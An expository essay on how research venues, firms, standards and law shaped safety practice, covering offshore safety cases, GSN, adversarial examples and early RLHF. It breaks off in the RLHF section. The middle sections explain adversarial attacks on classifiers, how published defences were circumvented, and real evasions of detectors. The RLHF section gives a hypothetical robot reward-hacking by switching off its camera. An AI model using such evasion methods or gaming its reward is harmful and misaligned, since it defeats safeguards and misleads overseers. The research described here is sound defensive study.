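# The influence of academic conferences and journals on AI safety and assurance, compared with companies, standards bodies and regulators

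## How research, companies, standards and law influence safety practice

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them, they fail, or they pursue goals nobody intended. AI assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Practice means what developers, auditors and operators do, which often differs from what papers recommend.

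A safety test may start with a university group that publishes it. A company then adds it to its release procedure, a committee writes it into a technical standard, and a regulator may later require proof that someone ran it. A law can also come first and create a need that researchers then try to meet. It is hard to tell how much academic conferences and journals contribute, because people move between universities, companies, standards bodies and regulators, and several of these institutions often work on the same idea at once.

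### Four channels

An academic venue is a conference, workshop or journal whose editors or programme chairs select papers on the advice of volunteer peer reviewers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, takes about four months from submission to decision, and a journal can take more than a year. Acceptance gives a paper standing among researchers, but engineers and others are not required to know about the paper or follow it.

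Inside an AI company, executives or the engineers they delegate to decide safety practice. They can change a test or a release condition in days, and the change then applies to everyone who works on the product. It has little force outside the company, though, and the managers who adopted a rule can usually drop it.

Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work through committees of experts, many of them employed by the companies that will use the standard. The experts seek consensus and the national members vote, which commonly takes around three years for an international standard. Smaller groups are not necessarily faster. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) sets out a way of drawing safety arguments. Users of the notation in universities and industry worked on the first version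 from 2007 to 2011, their review group stalled in 2014, and the second version came out in January 2018. A standard is voluntary until a contract or a law refers to it. Harmonised standards in the European Union have more legal force, because a firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the law once the authorities have officially cited it. European committees are now writing such standards for machine learning.

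Legislators and regulators have the most power because they can fine a firm or forbid it to operate, but they are slow. In the British offshore oil industry, a new safety regime took full effect more than seven years after the disaster that prompted it.

A channel is a place where someone makes a decision, regardless of who employs the person who had the idea. Professors and staff at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI submit papers to the same conferences and review each other's work. A conference paper by ten company employees has still gone through an academic venue, unlike a professor's blog post. Professors also sit on standards committees and help to draft laws. The second version of the notation standard names sixteen contributing organisations, and the only university among them is the one where the notation originated. Counting authors' employers therefore gives a different picture of academic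 influence from counting venues.

### Peer review and preprints

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a venue decides whether to accept it. At a machine-learning conference, typically three or more reviewers read the submission, often without knowing who wrote it, and score its novelty, soundness and clarity. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. Reviewers check whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. They seldom rerun the experiments, and they don't have to consider whether a method would work in a commercial product.

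A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv, whose moderators check topic and form but do not review the results. It can be online within days. Preprints make it harder to tell how much influence a conference had. If a company adopts a method from a preprint in March and a conference accepts the paper in September, the research influenced the company, but the conference's decision did not. The conference may still have had an indirect effect, because its deadline and prestige gave the authors a reason to do the work.

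### How a paper can change practice

The simplest way for research to influence safety practice is to supply a method that others can follow. Methods spread most readily when they solve a problem people already have, such as a legal duty that engineers do not know how to meet.

Researchers can also influence a company by publishing results that embarrass it. If a paper shows that a product on sale fails far more often for one group of customers than for another, the manufacturer may fix that problem without adopting anything else from the paper. For this to happen, the paper has to name the product and journalists or customers have to notice, so anonymous benchmark results put less pressure on manufacturers.

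Research also influences practice through vocabulary, though more slowly. Once people in companies and ministries share a term, contracts and regulations can use it. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, for example, Kelly (2003) compared the definitions of "safety case" in several industries' standards and proposed one that agreed with most of them. Under his definition, a safety case has to make a clear, complete and defensible argument that the system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". He included "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, and "context" because almost anything, even a house-brick, is dangerous if used wrongly.

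Research groups also change practice through the people they train. Students who learn a technique on a master's course take it to their employers, and this influence doesn't appear in citation counts.

Finally, a conference or journal can set rules for authors, such as requiring every submission to discuss possible harms. These rules apply to company researchers as well as academics, but only as authors, and don't cover their companies' products.

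### Four tests of influence

Showing that a paper changed practice takes more than showing that it could have. The easiest check is whether the paper came before the practice. If the practice came first, the paper cannot have caused it, although it may have refined the practice or helped it spread. For AI research, the relevant date is usually that of the preprint.

Details that a company policy or standard shares with a paper, such as terms, symbols, thresholds or even mistakes, are better evidence of influence. The more arbitrary the detail, the less likely it is that the two groups arrived at it separately.

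Researchers changing jobs can explain an influence that no document records. For example, an author may join a company or government agency, which adopts the author's method some months later. It is then hard to separate the influence of the published research from that of the researcher, who might have brought in the same idea without publishing it.

The hardest part of judging a paper's influence is working out what would have happened without it. Another group may have been about to publish the same method, or an accident may have already forced the industry to change. The evidence can only be indirect, such as a rival invention from the same years, a similar industry that never saw the research, or testimony from adopters who gain nothing by crediting one source over another.

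A citation by itself satisfies none of these tests. Authors cite work to build on it, but also to criticise it, satisfy a reviewer or lend authority to a decision they had already made. A reference in a standard shows that someone on the committee knew of the paper, but not that any engineer changed a design. Citations can also understate a paper's influence, because engineers who follow a method every day rarely write papers that cite it.

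### Piper Alpha and the compulsory safety case

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, came to dominate AI after 2012. By then, safety engineering was a mature field with established practices. In Britain, most changes in the field began with an accident and a law, and research followed to help people comply with the law.

On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental, set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 men. Within a week the government had set up a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's report to the Commons on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found that the underlying causes were communication failures and weak management control. Government inspectors had visited the platform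 regularly and found faults, but the inspection system put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

Cullen's main recommendation, out of 106, was that every operator should have to write a safety case and submit it to the regulator. The safety case would cover the company's safety management system, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape on each installation. New regulations would mostly set goals and leave the operator to show how it met them. The government accepted this.

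Legislation took two more years. Ministers made the safety case regulations in November 1992 and brought them into effect on 31 May 1993, with a transitional period, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator. From 30 November 1995, operating an installation in British waters was unlawful unless HSE had accepted its safety case. Operators had to show that they had adequate management systems and had reduced the risks from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. HSE estimated the industry's compliance costs to the end of 1995 at between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion.

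Britain's nuclear industry had been writing safety cases since the 1950s, and Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had built on the best existing practice in the offshore industry. The opposition's Frank Dobson reminded him that a committee under J. H. Burgoyne had recommended a goal-setting approach in 1980, eight years before the Piper Alpha disaster, and asked why virtually nothing had come of it. Wakeham replied by addressing a different part of the report, the majority view that the Department of Energy should keep responsibility for safety. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, observed that it often takes a major accident to make industry and legislators attend to the gaps in their rules.

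HSE also tried to find out what would have happened without the Regulations, which regulators seldom do. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies subject to them. Nine companies acknowledged that the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Of the other twelve, ten named the Cullen report as the main influence, and one respondent described the arrival of the Regulations as a "happy coincidence". The two influences are hard to separate, since the Regulations put Cullen's recommendations into law and companies could anticipate them. Still, the answers suggest that a good part of the change began after a public inquiry had identified the problems but before the legal duty took effect.

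### A notation from York

The law required an argument but did not specify how engineers should write one. *Safety Case Development*, a 1995 workshop paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid of the University of York, reported that safety cases were becoming larger, more complex and more costly to produce. Kelly later wrote that a company could have a document titled "Safety Case" without actually having a safety case. Many of those he had reviewed contained hundreds of pages of analysis but little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess at the argument.

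York's remedy was the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Rectangles contain claims, called goals in GSN. Parallelograms contain strategies, the reasoning that connects a claim to the claims beneath it. Circles refer to evidence, and ovals marked with the letter A contain assumptions. Solid-headed arrows lead from each claim down to its support, and hollow-headed arrows lead to the context or assumptions it rests on.

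Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital wants to use a model that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Element | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim G1 | Rectangle | The sorting model is acceptably safe to use in this hospital |
| Stated assumption A1 | Oval with an A | The model can do serious harm only by delaying an urgent scan |
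| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argue that the model rarely misjudges an urgent scan, and that a misjudged scan still gets a prompt reading |
| Sub-claim G2 | Rectangle | The model marks fewer than 1 in 100 urgent scans as routine |
| Evidence Sn1 | Circle | Test on 300 urgent scans from last year, with no misses |
| Sub-claim G3 | Rectangle | A radiologist reads every scan within four hours, whatever its mark |
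| Evidence Sn2 | Circle | Last year's time stamps, with no scan waiting longer |

In the diagram, G2 and G3 together are meant to be enough to establish G1, given A1. A reviewer can check each step separately. For G2, if the model missed 1 urgent scan in 100, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent scans would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and it would be smaller at any higher miss rate. Seeing no misses in the test is therefore fairly strong evidence for G2, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

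The drawing omits an assumption that both pieces of evidence depend on, which is that next year will resemble last year. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the images may differ from those in the test, and G2 loses its support. If two radiologists leave, G3 loses its support too. Once someone draws this assumption as a second oval, a reviewer can ask what the hospital will do when the equipment or staffing changes. But using the notation does not ensure that anyone will notice the omission. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument, and its sample diagram depends on an oval stating that all hazards have been identified.

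The idea behind GSN is older than Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, which usually gets the credit. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* traces it to two publicly funded projects, the second of which included Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register as partners. Early trials gave promising but inconsistent results because nobody had defined the notation exactly. Kelly's thesis defined it and added a step-by-step method. (York's account dates the thesis to 1998 in the text and 1999 in the references.) York wrote this account for the national assessment of university research, which awards funding partly for evidence of impact, so it had a financial interest in showing impact, but most of what it reports can be checked.

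GSN cannot have helped to bring about the legal duty, because the offshore Regulations came about six years before the thesis. According to York, GSN was first adopted in air traffic management, military aerospace and defence, and the offshore industry began using it around 2009.

Official texts provide good evidence of this influence. Part 10 of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, cites the thesis and presents GSN as a suitable technique. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 guidance on infusion pumps also cites the thesis. According to York, a 2006 manual from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol goes further by requiring GSN arguments in any safety case report. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* explains that such techniques grew out of academic work on the nature of reasoning.

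GSN spread through teaching and personal contact at least as much as through papers. York has taught it since 1995 on a master's degree and on short courses for industry, and the user club that its staff founded in 2006 had drawn 117 people from 52 companies by the time of the university's account. Citation counts would have reflected this spread poorly. By September 2013 Google Scholar listed 325 citations of the thesis, while Scopus, the stricter database, did not index it. York's group did publish in journals and at conferences, but the text that the standards cite is the thesis, which no conference or journal had selected.

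Engineers would probably have found something similar without York. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, developed its own notation of claims, arguments and evidence in the same period, and the Ministry of Defence's guidance treats GSN and claim trees as similar techniques. York defined GSN exactly and taught it for years, which helps to explain why it became the common notation. Regulators were the reason some industries wanted a notation at all. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six industries and found that the history of safety cases in Britain was closely linked to high-profile accidents, and that the regulator's approach was a key influence on their adoption. In defence, for example, a standard made the safety case an essential part of procurement in 1996. Kelly co-wrote the review, which makes its emphasis on regulators more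 credible.

None of this proves that safety cases improve safety. HSE reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk offshore, but it drew on a limited number of safety cases, and the managers it surveyed could not separate the effect of their new systems from other reasons for falling accident rates. Two decades later, Sujan and colleagues still called for research into whether the approach works and what it costs, and they reported the criticism that it can encourage a "tick-box" attitude. The best-known failure involved a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that exploded in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later told the nuclear industry that the history of the loss included the outsourcing of the aircraft's safety case in 2004 and 2005, which produced "a large amount of paper" (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no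 alarm. His inquiry did not object to GSN, which it described as a useful way to present a complex argument. A legal duty can therefore spread a method through an industry without anyone having measured its effect on safety, which is relevant to recent proposals to require safety cases for the most capable AI models.

### Early writing on advanced AI

Early writing about the dangers of advanced AI mostly appeared outside the main machine-learning journals and conferences. The statistician I. J. Good published his speculations about an "ultraintelligent machine" in a book series on computing in 1965. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, appeared at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a small meeting separate from the main machine-learning conferences. In the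 same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for AI as a global risk in a chapter of an edited book. His organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, issued much of its work as its own technical reports, and much of the argument took place on blogs. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. Even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley recast some of these worries as experiments for ordinary machine learning, circulated as a preprint.

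There were exceptions, mostly at workshops, and the main venues were not entirely closed to the subject. Much of the writing on it was philosophical and gave reviewers no experiment to assess. The safety case had come into use through accident investigations, duties that Parliament placed on operators, and inspectors who needed a better way to read safety arguments. None of these existed for the kind of machine that Good and Bostrom described, because nobody yet ran one.

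## Adversarial examples, from a 2013 paper to European law

Image classifiers, unlike the machines Good and Bostrom wrote about, were already running in 2013 and were easy to test. That year two groups showed that small, deliberate changes to an input could make a model misclassify it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. No accident or legal duty prompted the later work, which spread mainly through machine-learning conferences. The term entered an EU regulation in 2024.

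### The 2013 finding

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make each of several image-recognition networks give a wrong answer. The researchers, who worked at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, posted the preprint in December 2013 and presented it in 2014 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), then in its second year.

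The search starts with an image x that the network classifies correctly and a wrong label l. An optimisation program looks for the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The size of r is its Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The search found such a change for every image tried, in every network studied. AlexNet, the network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest had drawn attention to deep learning, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

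Random noise did much less damage. The classifier got none of the adversarial digits right, but it still got 51 per cent of a set of handwritten digits right when they had so much noise that people could hardly read them.

The altered images also fooled networks that were not used to make them. Digits altered to fool one network fooled a smaller network 20.3 per cent of the time, while random noise about one and a half times as strong never did. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. An attacker can therefore prepare examples on their own model and try them on someone else's.

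Other researchers also discovered adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits Biggio and his co-authors with finding the method independently in 2013 and traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004. Biggio's group called the attack "evasion", and the research would probably have continued under that name if Szegedy and colleagues had not published.

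### Many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation for these examples and a much faster way to generate them. All three researchers worked at Google, and they presented the paper at ICLR in 2015.

Their explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then increases the total. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total rises by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε.

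A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose a network multiplies each value by a weight of size 0.01 and adds the results, and that each value then changes by one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the changes push the total the same way, it moves by about 5.9. If their directions are random, most cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why random noise can leave a network's answer unchanged while a much fainter calculated pattern makes it fail.

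Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. They called it the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the measure of error used in training. The gradient ∇ₓ J measures how the error would change if a given pixel value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only whether that change is positive or negative, so every value moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the error. The attacker adds η to the image. This method takes one gradient calculation per image, whereas the earlier one needed a long search.

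In the paper's best-known picture, a change equal to the smallest step in an ordinary image file made the network GoogLeNet mislabel a panda. A larger change to handwritten digits (ε = 0.25) left them readable, but one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

The attack required so little computation that it could be used during training. In adversarial training, the network learns from both original and altered images, all with their correct labels. This cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2 per cent in one version and 90.4 in another. The improved network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4 per cent on the altered digits it got wrong.

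The attack has held up better than the explanation for it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation and found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews rival explanations, including one that says networks rely on features that predict the label well but that a tiny change can disturb. Researchers could use the attack without settling the question, and CleverHans, a free software library, reduced it to a single function call, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents.

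### The 2018 re-test

Researchers then proposed many defences. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes ICLR 2018 as "teeming with defense methods". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at the conference, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one claimed to stop only attackers without such access. They defeated six of the nine completely and one partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, performed as claimed.

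Most strong attacks follow the gradient in many small steps, and the seven defences that failed all made that gradient useless. Some added an operation with no usable gradient, others added randomness, and others ran the image through such a long calculation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Standard attacks then found few adversarial examples, although the examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues called this effect "obfuscated gradients".

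They found ways around each kind. Against several defences that cleaned up the image before classifying it, they ran the real clean-up but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. That gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Against random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Four of the results follow.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
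|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and adds a border at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds it, for example from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves it towards images that a second model finds likely | 46% | 9% |

A stronger version of adversarial training, by Madry and co-authors, kept 47 per cent accuracy under the same limit on pixel changes at which thermometer encoding fell to zero. Combining the two methods gave 30 per cent in the re-test, worse than adversarial training alone and below the 80 per cent that the inventors of thermometer encoding had reported for the combination.

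Peer reviewers had approved all nine papers. They would have had to devise and run a new attack to expose most of the failures, which conferences do not expect of volunteers. Attackers also have an easier task than inventors of defences, who have to rule out every possible attack because a single successful one refutes the defence.

Still, some warning signs were in the papers. The model that scored 80 per cent in the full-access test had scored only 67 per cent against examples prepared on a different network. An attacker with full access can do anything that an outsider can, so the full-access test must have been too weak. Another paper tested a randomised defence with a single gradient step. A careful reviewer could have questioned both results without running any code. ICLR's own ranking did not help readers either, because it gave an oral presentation to one of the methods that failed,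 a detector of adversarial examples, and only a poster to the adversarial training paper.

Nine papers from one conference are too few to give a general error rate for peer review, but they show that acceptance was poor evidence that a defence worked. The correction also came from academics, two at Berkeley and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They posted their preprint in February 2018, before the conference had met, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper that summer. Readers of the preprint therefore knew about the failures months before a second set of reviewers confirmed them.

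ICLR had made the re-test easier in some ways. Its list of accepted papers gave the critics a fixed set to examine, and the papers made numerical claims under stated conditions that others could check. Four of the nine papers already had complete public code. Athalye and colleagues rebuilt all the defences and published their versions along with the attacks.

They also urged inventors to try an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Seven years later Vassilev and colleagues gave the same advice, pointed to published guidelines for such tests, and noted the field's history of publishing defences that were later broken by stronger attacks. The re-test therefore changed what researchers expect of each other, though it did not end weak evaluations.

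### A guarantee within a radius

A mathematical proof avoids this cycle because it covers every attack of a given size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for AI, proved such a guarantee for classifiers of any design. They presented it at ICML in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees for randomized smoothing.

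In randomized smoothing, an ordinary classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. If a large majority of the noisy copies get the same label, a small change to the original image cannot overturn that majority.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

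R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64

The proof uses the worst classifier that would still give these probabilities, which has a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image 0.64 towards that boundary shifts it by 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, which lowers the majority from 90 per cent to exactly 50. Any smaller change leaves the original label ahead. The bound is the best possible because, beyond R, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

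If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a change of length 0.64 can alter one value by 163 of the 255 steps, or a thousand values by about five steps each. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by one step each, which is roughly what made GoogLeNet misclassify the panda, gives a length of about 1.52 and is outside the guarantee.

Nobody knows p₁ exactly, so the user has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to find a safe lower limit for its probability. This left at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a certified radius was too large, and it took 110 seconds per photograph. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, they could certify the correct label for 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. Larger radii needed more noise, which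 made the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. The version they used for a radius of 3.0 got 44 per cent of these right, compared with 67 per cent for the version at 0.5.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one used alone. It guarantees only that the answer will not change, so a user can certify a wrong answer. Each image needs its own calculation. Rotating a photograph or putting a sticker on a road sign usually changes the image by much more than R, even though a person would still recognise the object. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other kinds of change with other kinds of noise, along with a line of negative results. The guarantee does not cover tampering with the training data. Even inside the radius, an attacker may be able to make the vote so close that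 the system declines to answer.

### NIST's taxonomy and Article 15

The research reached official documents in Europe and the United States. The latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 (March 2025), is voluntary guidance based on an extensive literature review. Its six authors came from NIST, the American and British government AI institutes, Northeastern University and the network company Cisco. They wrote it to give later standards and practice guides a common language.

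The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding. Its Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which include many AI systems for medicine, recruitment and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

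| | Research papers | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | AI Act, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An input with a change that people can hardly see | "A modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" |
| Size of the change | A stated limit, such as 0.031 per pixel value | Often minimal, with no limit in the definition | No limit |
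| Evidence of protection | Accuracy under attack, or a certified radius | Tests with strong adaptive attacks | Measures suited to the circumstances and risks |
| Legal force | None | None | Binding |

Article 15(5) passes the easier tests of influence. Szegedy and colleagues coined "adversarial examples" in 2013, more than ten years before the Act, which pairs the term with "model evasion", close to the term that Biggio's group used that same year. Lawmakers are unlikely to have arrived at both terms independently. However, the route into the draft can't be determined from the shared wording, since an official could have picked up the terms from a paper, a company engineer or a security agency.

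European law adopted the concept of adversarial examples but not the measurements researchers use. Another team can refute a research claim such as "47 per cent accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031". Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and sets no figure. Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Omitting a figure is reasonable in a law that covers many kinds of product, since no single limit on pixel changes would suit both a medical scanner and a program that ranks job applications. However, it leaves the main technical decision to whoever writes the standards.

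The word "robustness" also means something different in the Act than in machine-learning research. Researchers use it for resistance both to attacks and to accidental changes in the data, as Nolte and colleagues describe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults under robustness in paragraph 4, and attacks under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, still uses "robustness" for a system's ability to work as intended while someone tries to get around its safeguards. Developers who searched the Act only for that word could therefore miss the requirements on attacks. Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the provisions and wrote their analysis partly to help the people drafting harmonised standards.

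*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) identifies at least 20 duties in the Act that concern security, safety or robustness, and cites Article 15(5) as an example of one that explicitly requires protection from adversarial attacks. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) notes that the Act separately requires "adversarial testing" from developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks.

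### Effects on developers

Researchers clearly changed their practice. They routinely attack their own defences, use shared software to do it, and expect critics to try harder attacks. There is much less evidence about companies that sell image classifiers, and none of it comes from a broad survey of what their engineers do. The law cannot yet have forced a change, because the duties in Article 15 do not apply yet.

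Developers had good reasons to hesitate before adopting these defenses. According to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarial training and randomized smoothing both reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so customers would notice the lower accuracy every day but see the benefit only during an attack. Formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a model's output, requires a lot of computation.

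Real attackers have also found simpler methods than those in the papers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites used to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The criminals had cropped, masked or blurred images without calculating any gradients. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later accused a man of using wigs to get past its checks as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

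A robustness certificate with a radius of 0.64 covers only small changes to an image, so it would do little against someone wearing a wig. These cases support the broad definitions in NIST's taxonomy and the AI Act, which do not require the change to be small. They also suggest that much of the academic work studied attacks that researchers could measure well but fraudsters seldom used. Defenders of that work can reply that testing against the strongest possible attacker reveals weaknesses before criminals learn to exploit them. Vassilev and colleagues give this reason for studying attackers with full access to the model.

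The problem has since spread beyond image classifiers, as people have repeatedly found ways to get chatbots past their developers' restrictions. For classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues still listed adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences in 2025, described the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, and called for more research. Research papers have also begun to cite the law. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, cites Article 15 of the AI Act.

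## Learning from human preferences, from a 2017 conference paper to commercial chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind presented the method at a conference in 2017, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT five years later. Like adversarial training, RLHF began as safety research. Companies have a reason to avoid adversarial training because it makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, but customers liked the results of RLHF.

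### A preprint that set an agenda

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five ways in which a machine-learning system could cause an accident. They thought discussion of superintelligent machines often lacked precision, so they chose problems that researchers could already test, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way (a side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). It can't ask a person about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

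The 2016 preprint *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not seem to have appeared at a main conference, but researchers read it anyway. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) called it a commonly cited taxonomy and compared three of its problems with real cases to find what such frameworks miss. The 2017 paper on human feedback cites the preprint as a reason for the work, but two of the preprint's six authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also worked on the 2017 paper and would have known about these problems anyway.

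### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to choose actions that earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but it is hard to write a formula that measures how well an egg has been scrambled, and a program may satisfy a careless formula in a way nobody wanted.

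Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the rule from people's judgements instead. Three processes run side by side:

1. A neural network called the policy chooses the actions of a simulated robot or game player. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
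3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for each moment so that the clips people prefer get the higher totals.

The third process needs a formula that turns rewards into choices. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

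Only the difference between the totals matters. If A scores 1 more than B, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. With equal scores it is 0.5, and if A scores 3 more it is about 0.95. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. When A scores 1 more, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers 0.73 to about 0.71. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published the basic formula in 1952, and chess ratings work in a similar way.

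The method needed little human time. People took three to five seconds over each comparison, and on eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those of reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program did well at some but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated the cost at about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing.

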